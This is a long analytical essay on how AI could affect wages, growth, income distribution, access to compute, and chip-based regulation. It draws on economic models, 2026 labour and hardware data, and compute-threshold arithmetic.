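(1% + 0.27 × 35%) ÷ 0.23 ≈ 45% a year

In Hanson's model, the economy now doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years, partly because a quarter of production has switched to a technology that improves very quickly, and partly because factories can make as many workers as investors will pay for, while the human population grows slowly. Replacing Hanson's figure for the technology's improvement with the 49% annual gain in chips' price-performance since 2023 raises the growth rate to about 51%.

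Hanson also considers customers who insist on being served by a person. If a fairly small preference of this kind keeps labour's exponent at 0.05, wages rise with output instead of collapsing. Growth changes only modestly, and the economy still doubles every 27 months.

Hanson calls these estimates conservative because the model assumes that technology improves no faster after machines take over than before. But it also assumes that investors can build any machine instantly and that machines never wear out, which raises growth. In another variant, technology improves with production experience. Cutting labour's exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 then shortens the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth accelerates without limit. The model isn't much use for forecasting when its results depend so heavily on the third decimal place of the exponent.

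In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson imagines an economy whose workers are mostly brain emulations. Anyone with a spare computer could copy an emulation of an excellent lawyer, so competition would push its wage down to roughly the cost of running it. Hanson guesses that such an economy might double every month or so, and that ordinary people would live on their investments. The hardware isn't cheap enough yet. An emulation that needs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would cost $2,740 an hour to run at October 2026 hardware rents, more than almost any lawyer charges.

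### Automation against investment

Machines also make people more productive, and Korinek and Suh's main model tracks both effects. It ranks all the tasks in the economy by how much computing a machine needs to do them. As computers improve, they can do a growing fraction Φ of the tasks. Labour stays scarce, and earns more than capital, as long as

*K*/*L* > Φ/(1 − Φ)

where *K* is capital and *L* is labour, in units that do equal amounts of any automated task. The model economy begins with 4.6 units of capital per worker and 61% of tasks automated. With that much capital, labour loses its advantage when machines can do 82% of tasks. So many people then crowd into the remaining 18% that an extra worker is worth no more than an extra machine. In the model's units, the wage is 1.40 at the start and 0.50 after the collapse, a fall of almost two thirds. The collapse comes while people still have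 tasks that no machine can do.

Investment can prevent it by raising *K*. Korinek and Suh simulate four paths:

| Scenario | What machines can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise with output, about 2% a year |
| Baseline | Everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive | Everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
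| Burst of automation | Many tasks within a few years, but never all | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

After full automation in the baseline scenario, the economy grows by 18% a year. If some tasks always remain for people, wages still end up collapsing when the share of remaining tasks that machines take over each year exceeds

(*A* − ρ − δ) ÷ η = (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1) ÷ 2 = 18%

*A* is productivity, δ is the rate at which capital wears out, ρ is people's impatience to consume, and η measures their reluctance to let consumption vary over time. The result is the rate at which capital can grow in the long run, 18% a year. Faster automation makes wages grow faster until its pace reaches half that rate, 9% a year. Between 9% and 18%, wages still grow, but faster automation makes them grow more slowly.

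The percentages come from illustrative settings and are a poor guide to where the danger lies in a real economy. The useful result is that the same amount of automation can raise wages if it arrives slowly and sharply reduce them if it arrives quickly. Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2018) found a similar pattern with quite different assumptions in *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?*, an International Monetary Fund paper. In their main model, robots reduce real wages at first and eventually raise them, but the recovery can take generations.

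### When computing can do everything essential

In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) looks further ahead, to an economy in which computers can do every kind of work and their number keeps rising. He calls work "bottleneck" if it has to expand for the economy to keep growing, as producing energy or food does. The rest is "supplementary", and perhaps includes live performance and hospitality. Computers eventually do all of the bottleneck work, alone or beside people, but people may still do some supplementary work because it isn't worth the computing power.

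If all work is bottleneck work, output in the long run is simply

*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + the computing that would replace all human workers)

where *Q* is the economy's total computing and *A* is what a unit of computing produces. Before this point, people and computers multiply each other's output. Afterwards their contributions only add up, and a person earns *A* times the computing needed to replace them. This is the bookkeeper's wage cap again, extended to the whole economy. Somebody who does supplementary work earns even less than their replacement would cost, since otherwise a computer would be doing the job.

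Wages stop growing while computing continues to grow, so labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. Labour's share can't exceed people's share of all computing, counting brains as computers. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, and counting only working hours, people's share of computing was about 94% at the end of 2026. If the stock of chips somehow kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would be 0.2% by the end of 2036, or 15% if a brain does 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. This limit applies only once software can do all the work, but it suggests how quickly hardware could reduce labour's share after that.

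Restrepo nevertheless concludes that total wages end up higher than they were before AI. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so as a group they must earn at least that much in the new economy. In Korinek and Suh's model, by contrast, workers lose two thirds of their pay because they start with factories and tools that make them far more productive, and automation draws that capital away to other tasks. Their wage falls to 0.50, exactly what a worker in that model would produce with no capital. Restrepo's workers start with only their own skills, so they have no such capital to lose.

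Real workers use a lot of capital, so Korinek and Suh's warning seems closer to the actual risk. Restrepo accepts that the argument about a separate zone fails if the economy also depends on other scarce resources, such as land, because the zone would have to compete for them. The combined income from wages and those resources would still rise, but people who own no land could be worse off.

The path to this economy depends on what is holding automation back. If computing is scarce, machines take over each kind of work gradually, as it becomes worth the cost of the hardware, and wages change smoothly. If the algorithms are missing, a breakthrough can automate a profession as soon as it arrives, and the profession's pay drops at once. This is the hardware overhang applied to the labour market. The chip shortage of 2026 points towards the gradual path, but AI is still bad at judgement, and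 more chips alone may not fix that. Accountants and managers may therefore face a sharper adjustment than call-centre workers have so far.

### How fast could the economy grow?

Rich countries have long had fairly steady growth and a fairly stable division of income between labour and capital. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews how AI might break either pattern. The main argument for much faster growth is that a shortage of workers limits what investment can add today. A second factory adds less than the first if there is nobody to staff it. If the factory's output can also buy machine workers, investment can double factories and workers together, which doubles production, and the economy can grow as fast as it can reinvest.

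Growth could speed up further if machines also do research. In Restrepo's model, output grows faster than computing does, but at a steady rate. In one version of Korinek and Suh's model, output becomes infinite in a finite time, and wages rise with it even though labour's share of income falls. The models differ because Restrepo fixes the growth of computing in advance, while Korinek and Suh let a richer economy build more machines. The second assumption is more realistic for the next few decades, as long as land, energy and materials don't run short.

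The remaining human tasks are a serious obstacle to growth. In Korinek and Suh's model, with 90% of tasks automated and unlimited machines, output could reach at most 23 times its starting level. Nearly all the income would then go to the people doing the last tenth. Still, a 23-fold increase is equal to about a century of growth at 3% a year, so an economy could grow explosively for a while before it reached that limit. By Restrepo's reasoning, the limit disappears if the last tenth is supplementary. String quartet performances, for example, are supplementary because a shortage of them wouldn't stop anyone from building power stations. But a legal requirement for human engineers to approve each power station could still limit growth.

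Physical limits apply even when software can do everything. A chip that matches a brain still needs a body to do physical work such as unblocking a drain, and robots need factories, metals and energy. Restrepo assumes that computers can control machinery wherever the work requires it. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, that earns a tenth of all income, it slows the economy without protecting workers. Even in their business-as-usual scenario, wages then peak after about ten years, labour stops being scarce after 25, and growth eventually ends.

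Organisations also take time to change. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they see a widening gap between its performance on work with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended work. Korinek and Suh's model can also account for slow organisational change, since they treat a company's working methods as a form of capital that it has to build up before it can use a new technology.

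Even people who expect very rapid growth disagree about when it could begin. Ege Erdil co-wrote a 2023 review of the arguments for explosive growth from AI. In a November 2026 debate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

There is a good case for growth several times faster than today's if machines can do nearly all work, including physical work. The case is much weaker for the AI of 2026. The argument that institutions adapt slowly is strongest for existing companies, which have to change habits and reorganise staff. A new company that starts with AI workers has less to change, so competition could shorten the delay in industries that are easy to enter. Competition would help less in hospitals, courts and electricity grids, where newcomers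 need permission.

### The labour market in 2026

The clearest sign of trouble is in hiring. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than growth from 2005 to 2019 would predict. The actual number is about 31.9 million, a shortfall of 4 to 5%. White-collar employment has fallen by 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

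The researchers point to higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. The timing supports their caution, because the decline began a few months after ChatGPT's release, when AI could do very little office work unaided. A projection from 2019 also assumes that white-collar work would have kept growing at its old pace, which nobody can check. In industries that use a lot of AI, the entry-level share of job postings is 3 to 8% below its recent average, but it has not fallen in the economy as a whole, which hints more specifically at AI.

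Payroll records give stronger evidence about young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses data through September 2025 from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones, after accounting for company-wide shocks. Experienced workers' employment held steady. The losses were concentrated where AI replaces work instead of assisting with it, and they remained when the researchers excluded technology companies.

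Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers adjusted mostly through the number of jobs rather than pay. Edlich and Slok (2026) found the reverse in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study for the investment firm Apollo. They compared 321 occupations using records of how people use Anthropic's Claude. After 2023, real wage growth was 6.7% lower in heavily exposed occupations, with no detectable effect on employment. The lowest-paid quarter of workers lost 10.7%, while top earners had no measurable loss. Edlich and Slok estimated the total loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

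Both employment findings could be true, because an occupation can lose its youngest workers without shrinking. The findings on pay are harder to reconcile. The payroll study follows individuals within companies, which makes it easier to separate the effects of AI from those of other changes. Employers also rarely cut the pay of current employees, so a wage cap would probably show up first as fewer new hires.

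Call centres come closest to a direct test of machine labour, since chatbots can now handle much of the work. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts employment in October 2026 at 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight show lower employment than a year earlier. In middle-income countries, call-centre jobs grew in step with other office jobs until ChatGPT appeared, but have since stalled or declined while the others kept growing. About half of the workers who leave call centres take other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. Only 10.8% move into better-paid work such as technical support or software.

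But the outsourcing industry is still growing in some of the places where it should be most vulnerable. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that outsourcing firms in the Philippines employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and have continued to expand. Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* quotes Slok's view that AI is "fueling its expansion".

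The wage cap can explain part of this. The global decline started in high-income countries, where a chatbot replaces an expensive worker. In Manila the same chatbot saves much less, and AI tools may make Filipino staff good enough to win work from abroad. The Philippine figure also covers more than call centres. To the extent that low wages explain the growth, it is temporary, because the cost of a chatbot keeps falling. TaskUs, a large outsourcing company, already expects AI agents to cut the cost of customer support by 25 to 50%.

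A fall of 5.3% in nearly three years is far smaller than the collapse in the models. AI has probably begun to reduce hiring for some junior and routine jobs, but we can't tell from these figures whether this is the start of a collapse or an ordinary change in which jobs exist.

### Who would receive the income?

When a machine replaces a worker, much of the money that paid the wage goes at first to whoever owns the scarce part, which in 2026 meant chips and memory. If manufacturers catch up with demand, competition passes most of the gain to customers as lower prices. Chip owners then earn only an ordinary profit on each machine, but there are so many machines that these profits add up to most of the economy's income. Land and minerals can also become more valuable, because nobody can manufacture more of them.

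Owning capital would therefore matter much more than it does today. Suppose someone has a $50,000 salary and earns $10,000 a year from investments. At the rates in Hanson's model, ten years of machine labour would cut the salary to about $1,600. If the investments kept their share of the economy, they would pay about $900,000 a year. Someone with the same job but no investments would have only the $1,600. Hanson notes that average human income can rise rapidly while wages fall below what a person needs to live on, as long as people keep their share of the capital.

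Restrepo, who sits on an economic advisory council for Anthropic, mentions two ways to spread the gains. Governments could tax them and pay everyone a universal income, or treat computing as a public resource, like land, and distribute what it earns. Paying $1,000 a month to each of roughly 270 million American adults would cost $3.2 trillion a year, about a tenth of the economy. If the economy doubled, the same payments would take half that share. The difficult period is before that growth arrives, when workers are already losing income and governments still raise much of their revenue by taxing wages. Public ownership avoids part of that problem, but only if a government acquires its stake before the assets become extremely valuable.

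Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents on economic policy, thinks governments should aim for full employment instead of relying on cash payments. In an essay that Irwin and Brown describe, he proposes using revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. Under full employment, employers compete for staff, so workers can demand better pay and conditions. Jobs also give people a role. Restrepo's title, *We Won't be Missed*, refers to the worry that half the population could stop working in an economy run on computing and hardly anyone would notice.

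Sperling's plan works best if people go on preferring human carers and teachers. Korinek and Suh find that reserving enough jobs, such as judge and priest, for people can keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. They also calculate that if a government slows automation to the pace that is best for wages, wages grow exponentially instead of collapsing. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually loses almost all of what it could have produced. At some point it would be cheaper to let the machines work and pay people from the proceeds.

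*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) argues that policy has to be adaptive because the scenarios differ so much. Cash support that rises automatically when labour's share of income falls would fit that advice, since it costs little if the share doesn't fall. Restrepo also wants workers to pool the risk of a sudden transition, in which some professions lose their income years before others. National schemes of either kind would leave out many of the people most exposed, such as call-centre workers in Manila, who have no vote in the countries that could tax the chips.

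## Who would have access to the hardware?

Anyone can rent an H100 for $2.74 an hour, and by Carlsmith's best guess it does as much computing as a human brain. Renting a million of them at that price would cost about $24 billion a year, and even a customer with that much money would struggle to find them, because a million H100s is about 2% of the world's AI computing power. A customer that large usually has to wait for new chips, buildings and electricity, whereas a small one can use spare capacity.

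Manufacturers can't make many more AI chips at short notice. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and a similar share of its advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor. That left little of either for expanding production.

### Four kinds of access

People can get computing power in four ways, which differ in price and in who can take it away.

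| Kind of access | Price in late 2026 | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a device | $5,000 to $9,500 for the best gaming card | Nobody, once the owner has downloaded a model |
| Renting by the hour | $2.74 for an H100 | The cloud company |
| Using a company's model | From a fraction of a cent per question to hundreds of dollars a day | The company that runs the model |
| Training a frontier model | About $190 million for 10²⁶ FLOP | The chips' owner, if the developer rents |

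Someone who uses a company's model needs no special hardware, but the company can raise the price, watch for misuse or refuse a request. People who rent or own hardware can run any open-weight model on it and change the model as they like.

Training is out of reach for nearly everyone. The $190 million is the rent for H100s working at 40% of their peak speed. To finish 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, a developer needs about 29,000 of them, connected closely enough to work as one machine. Some runs are larger. Epoch AI roughly estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Renting that much computing would cost about $950 million. Neither dollar figure includes failed runs or staff.

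### Who owns the chips, and who uses them

Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or roughly 5 million H100-equivalents, and Meta owned about a tenth, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic own much less. They mostly rent from cloud companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026).

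OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Anthropic probably used more than 1 million, and xAI, now part of SpaceX, used 600,000 to 700,000. Together they had 20 to 30% of the AI computing power then in operation. The total was probably still below half with the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta included. Much of the rest ran other kinds of AI, such as social media recommendation systems, or served smaller developers. These figures are tentative because Google and Meta don't publish how they divide their chips.

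Renting makes the leading developers dependent on their competitors. Google sells its own AI models and rents chips to OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year.

The leaders' share is probably growing. Epoch AI gives a simple projection in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's computing power and expand fourfold a year, while the world total expands threefold:

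20% × (4 ÷ 3)⁵ ≈ 84% after five years

Epoch AI calls this projection naive, and something would probably slow the rise. Spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so once the leading companies use most of the supply, they can grow only as fast as the whole industry. But even half of the projected rise would give two companies about half of the world's AI computing power.

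If a brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is Carlsmith's best guess, the chips OpenAI used at the end of 2025 could supply as many hours of work as 7 million full-time employees, more than three times as many as the largest employer has. If a brain does 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the chips could supply the hours of only about 71,000. But once the world's chips can supply more hours of work than all human workers, perhaps between 2030 and 2035, a company with 40% of those chips would have more labour than any country has today.

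### Countries, universities and small firms

The largest AI data centre is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site at 81,000 H100-equivalents, which implies about 1.2 million for Colossus 2. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 in early 2028.

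Chip production is even more unequal. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and gets nearly three times as much computing from each gigabyte. By 2028 the gap in memory should shrink to 11 times, but the gap in computing per gigabyte should grow to nine. Multiplying the two gives the overall gap:

2026: 73 × 3 ≈ 220

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

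The Council on Foreign Relations likewise concludes that Huawei could increase production a hundredfold by 2027 and still make less than half as much computing power as Nvidia. Besides Huawei's chips, Chinese companies use imported ones and rent others abroad. Chinese developers make most of the best open-weight models, so a country can evidently have AI nearly as capable as the best while having far less hardware to run it on.

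There is much less evidence about poorer countries. Chips cost about the same there, but wages are lower. An hour on an H100 costs $2.74, which is less than a tenth of the wage of a bookkeeper who earns $30 an hour, but more than a typical hourly wage in many poorer countries. Most people there will probably use a company's AI model on their phones, because many customers can then share one chip.

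Phones are also getting more expensive. The research firm IDC expects the average smartphone to cost $581 in 2026, up 27.6% in a year (Burke, Williams and Thang, 2026, *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market*). *Demand destruction is now measurable* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an AI-written report, cites a prediction by IDC's Nabila Popal that phones under $100 will become "permanently uneconomical". Manufacturers had been selling 171 million of these a year. If Popal is right, some people will lose access to AI because they can't afford a phone, even if the AI itself is cheap.

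Universities can afford to run AI but not to train frontier models. A $1 million grant rents about 365,000 hours on H100s, enough for 5 × 10²³ FLOP. That is more than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, but only about a thousandth of the estimated training compute for Grok 4. An academic group can study how small models learn and test open-weight models, but it can't repeat a leading company's experiments at full scale.

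Small firms have less bargaining power when hardware is scarce. *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that manufacturers imposed these increases months after customers had signed contracts. Financial firms paid anyway because the computing was worth more to them than the increase. A firm with a fixed budget might have to cancel its order.

Using a company's model avoids the cost of a server, but heavy use is expensive too. Epoch AI notes that Apple reportedly lets some engineers use up to $300 of tokens a day. Over 250 working days, that limit comes to $75,000, about the cost of another employee. Epoch AI expects that if demand keeps growing faster than supply, the best models will get more expensive to use and everyday users will move to smaller ones.

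### The access effect and the performance effect

Falling costs help both small and large buyers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that the same amount of money buys better performance each year, so the biggest spenders can do things nobody could do before.

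In their model, a developer who invests *i* dollars in training gets performance

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

The function *f*ₕ converts dollars into computation and improves as chips get cheaper. The function *f*ₐ converts computation into performance and improves as algorithms get better.

Suppose a university spends $1 million on training a model and a company spends $1 billion. Each year, chips provide 1.49 times as much computation per dollar and algorithms become three times as efficient, so a dollar buys about 4.5 times as much training as it did the year before. The table shows what each budget is worth at 2026 efficiency.

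| Year | University | Company |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $1 million | $1 billion |
| 2028 | $20 million | $20 billion |
| 2031 | $1.8 billion | $1.8 trillion |

The university can match the company's 2026 model after

ln(1,000) ÷ ln(4.5) ≈ 4.6 years

By then the company's budget also buys a thousand times as much. The university gets every capability 4.6 years after the company does.

Leading developers have raised their spending 3.5-fold a year since 2020. If this company does the same instead of keeping its budget fixed, the university needs 1.8 years to repeat each year of the company's progress, and the lag keeps growing. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better algorithms may also help small budgets less than large ones. If algorithms improved the university's efficiency only 1.5-fold a year, its first wait would be 8.6 years instead of 4.6. Leading developers have also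 stopped publishing many of their methods, so outsiders may have to rediscover them.

When performance on a task reaches a ceiling, developers with less money can catch up. Pilz and colleagues give the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s. More spending hardly improves them, so the biggest spenders have little advantage. Much office work could go the same way, because a firm whose model already does its accounts without mistakes would gain nothing from a better one for that job.

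A small lead stays valuable when people compete directly. A trading firm whose model is slightly faster than its rivals' can take most of the profit, and a lawyer needs a better argument than the opponent's. Early leaders can also keep customers after losing their technical advantage, for instance by building AI into an office program that a company already uses.

### What a home computer can run

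The university would wait 4.6 years if it had to train its own model. If a developer publishes a model's parameters, others only have to pay to run it, and the wait falls to months.

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models of early 2026 were four months behind the best closed ones on its capabilities index. The gap had been about three months in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Public tests probably understate the gap, because developers can train on the questions, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months where the questions were public and eight to ten months where they were private.

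Open-weight models have become useful for real work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) argues that hardly anyone used DeepSeek's famous R1 model of January 2025 for economically valuable work, but that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow fast. *Moonshot AI releases weights for Kimi-K3* (Ferreira, 2026) describes K3 as almost as good as frontier models.

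But the best open models don't fit on a home computer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each. Holding them in memory takes 18 H100s, which together rent for about $49 an hour. A small company could afford that during working hours, especially if its staff shared the model, but few individuals could.

Smaller models lag further behind. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single top gaming card could run models as good as the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. A newer comparison shows a similar lag. Qwen 3.5 Flash, a 35-billion-parameter model that Alibaba released in February 2026, scored 144.9 on Epoch AI's index. At four bits per parameter it takes up about 18 gigabytes, which fits on a gaming card. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led the index with almost the same score in March 2025, eleven months earlier. Because the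 scores are uncertain, the gap could be several months shorter or longer.

If private tests would add about four months here too, the real lag is around 15 months. A lag matters more now because AI is improving faster. When METR's time horizons doubled every seven months, a model 11 months behind the leader could handle tasks about a third as long. With a doubling every 3.6 months, it could handle tasks an eighth as long, or an eighteenth if it were 15 months behind. The leading public models reach 27 hours, so a good home model might manage tasks of one and a half to three hours. This is a rough guess because METR measures horizons mostly for leading models.

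The lag may have shrunk since February, because developers have found ways to fit larger models on the same machines. Most big open models use only a small part of their parameters for each token, so a computer can keep the rest in slower, cheaper memory. Recent examples include:

- Alibaba's Qwen 4 model with 57 billion parameters, which needs 21 to 25 gigabytes of memory. As Downing (2026), in *Alibaba’s latest Qwen 4 model lowers the barrier for local AI*, explains, 20 billion of the parameters form a lookup table that can stay on the computer's solid-state drive.
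- A model with 145 billion parameters from Edge0 (2026), which runs on a laptop with 29 gigabytes of memory and generates more than 80 tokens a second.
- DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with 748 billion parameters. Axel Labs' *Unmodified 748B DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on one RTX 4090* (2026) describes running it at 79 tokens a second with one gaming card, though the machine also had a server processor and used 468 gibibytes of ordinary memory.

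Someone whose computer has very little memory can still run a huge model, but slowly. The experimental program in Ferreira (2026), *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model*, runs a 1.5-terabyte model with 25 gigabytes of memory. The program is too slow for conversation, but might be fast enough for a job that can run overnight.

### The price of memory

These methods all replace expensive chips with ordinary memory, which has also become expensive. Burke and colleagues found that the average price of a 32-gigabyte kit rose 363% in the year to September 2026. They also found 512 gigabytes, about what the DeepSeek machine needs, on sale for $23,811, up from $4,200.

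Graphics cards have also become more expensive and harder to buy. Nvidia's RTX 5090 cost less than $2,500 in August 2025. A year later, a standard model cost $5,090, according to TechSpot's *A standard RTX 5090 now costs $5,090*. The card then disappeared from American online shops, and resellers asked up to $9,500 for it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US*.

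Data centres are the main cause of the rise in memory prices. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that memory makers' revenue rose 369% in a year while they shipped only about 4% more, which implies that prices rose to about 4.5 times their earlier level. People have responded by buying fewer PCs, and worldwide shipments fell by 20% in a year (Hale, 2026, *The RAMpocalypse has led global PC shipments to drop 20 percent*).

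Owning a machine still costs little per hour if it runs constantly. Over three years of constant use, $23,811 of memory costs 91 cents an hour. But the buyer has to pay the full price at the start, and a home computer sits idle most of the time. At two hours a day, the same memory costs about $11 an hour, four times the rent of an H100.

High memory prices push people from owning hardware towards renting it or using a company's model. Burke and colleagues note that Amazon expects more customers to consider its cloud services as a result. They report that memory makers are signing longer contracts with fewer customers, which could keep prices high for home users even after production grows. TechRadar's *Are you ready for the RAM crisis to last another 3 years?* (2026) reports a prediction that the shortage will last at least another three years.

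### Wide access or a few owners?

Some people expect cheap hardware to give nearly everyone capable AI. Open-weight models are months rather than years behind the frontier, and nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. Many jobs have a performance ceiling, so a slightly older model is good enough. Competition among companies that sell access to the same open models also keeps prices close to cost. If 100 million people each ran one agent on a home computer, together they would run about as many agents as Li and Bye expect the world's data centres to run with frontier models around the end of 2027, although the home agents would be weaker.

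Wide access also gives more people the ability to do harm. Pilz and colleagues expect that dangerous capabilities will usually appear first in the largest developers' models and then reach everyone else. The delay gives defenders some time to prepare, but not much, since open-weight models are about four to ten months behind. A developer whose model can find security flaws, for example, can help companies fix them before criminals have a similar model.

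In some fields, such as biology, a head start may not be enough, because designing a toxic agent could be easier than finding a cure. Specialised models can also be dangerous even if they take little hardware to train. Pilz and colleagues point out that an early version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train. Renting that much computing now costs about $190.

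Others expect a few owners to control most machine labour. Anyone with suitable hardware can run a published model, but someone with a million chips can run far more copies than someone with one. Extra copies help most with work that can be divided up, such as testing drugs, searching software for flaws or doing AI research. In politics, too, a group with a million AI campaigners could overwhelm one with a hundred.

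Machine labour could also give its owners unusual power, because a company with millions of AI workers could do things that human staff would have stopped. Large projects today need the cooperation of many people, who can strike, resign or report a crime. AI workers might refuse some orders too, but whoever controls their training has a lot of influence over which ones.

Wide access also depends on the very few organisations that can afford to train something like Kimi K3, and they don't have to publish their models. Alibaba has released many open models, but Epoch AI lists Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through Alibaba's own service. If the main Chinese developers stopped publishing, home users would keep the models they had but fall further behind each month.

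The owners also face limits. Five large developers compete in the United States alone, and customers can switch between them. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on cloud companies, which depend on chip makers, and governments have authority over all of them. Concentrated ownership of hardware would lead to concentrated power only if one company gained a lead that the others couldn't close, or if several acted together.

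Many people can have access to capable AI while a few organisations control much of the machine labour, and in late 2026 both are already partly true. For ordinary services such as bookkeeping, tutoring or routine programming, wide access seems likely to matter more, because one good agent is enough and competition keeps it cheap. For research, security and political influence, the number of agents each user can run matters more, and the trend favours the largest users of chips. Cheaper hardware alone won't reverse that trend, because it lets the largest users run more agents too.

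## Could governments still regulate AI through chips?

Governments chose to regulate AI through chips because almost everything else that goes into AI is easy to copy. Once somebody publishes an algorithm or a finished model, others can copy it for free, and no government can collect the copies. A chip sits in one place and does one customer's work at a time. Chip rules can still reach anyone who needs a lot of computing, but they miss more AI developers as capable systems need less hardware.

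Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made the standard case for regulating chips in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Large AI projects are easy to detect because training a leading model takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. In 2023, only about 140 data centres worldwide were in the 100-megawatt class. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Officials can count chips and look up their speeds, but they have no good way to measure a researcher's talent. The supply chain is also very narrow. TSMC makes most of the leading chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells.

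When a capable system needs little hardware, the biggest loss for regulators is the ability to detect it. A 100-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 29,000 H100s, which draw roughly 40 megawatts with their servers and cooling. Sixteen H100s draw about 22 kilowatts, no more than a fast home car charger. Governments can still withhold chips from people who have yet to buy or rent them, but not from those who already own enough. They can also still count chips, but the count is a worse guide to what the owner can do. The narrow supply chain is affected least, since even a small system runs on chips from the same few factories, but it only gives governments control over future chips.

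### How a training threshold wears away

Several laws use a training compute threshold, an amount of computation above which a rule applies to a model. Developers can calculate how much compute a model will use before they start training it, but nobody can reliably predict how dangerous it will be. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, call the threshold a "pragmatic, albeit indirect, proxy" for risk.

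The proxy gets worse as technology improves. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP now costs about $190 million in H100 time, if the chips work at 40% of their peak speed. Suppose that a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing each year, and that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result threefold each year. After five years, matching the result of today's run costs

$190 million ÷ (1.49 × 3)⁵ ≈ $0.1 million

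The new run uses only 10²⁶ ÷ 3⁵ ≈ 4 × 10²³ FLOP, so a law that starts at 10²⁶ doesn't apply to it.

The answer depends mostly on how fast algorithms improve. Even if chips got no cheaper, better algorithms would reduce the cost of the run to about $780,000. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a range of 1.8- to 5.3-fold a year for algorithmic progress. The table varies this rate and keeps the hardware trend fixed. Its last column shows how long the run would take on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that one proposed treaty would leave unmonitored.

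| Yearly improvement in algorithms | FLOP needed after five years | Cost after five years | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | $26 million | 495 years |
| 1.8-fold | 5 × 10²⁴ | $1.4 million | 26 years |
| 3-fold | 4 × 10²³ | $110,000 | 2 years |
| 5.3-fold | 2 × 10²² | $6,200 | 6 weeks |

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates as high as 60-fold a year. At that rate the run would cost three cents in 2031, so the rate is unlikely to last five years.

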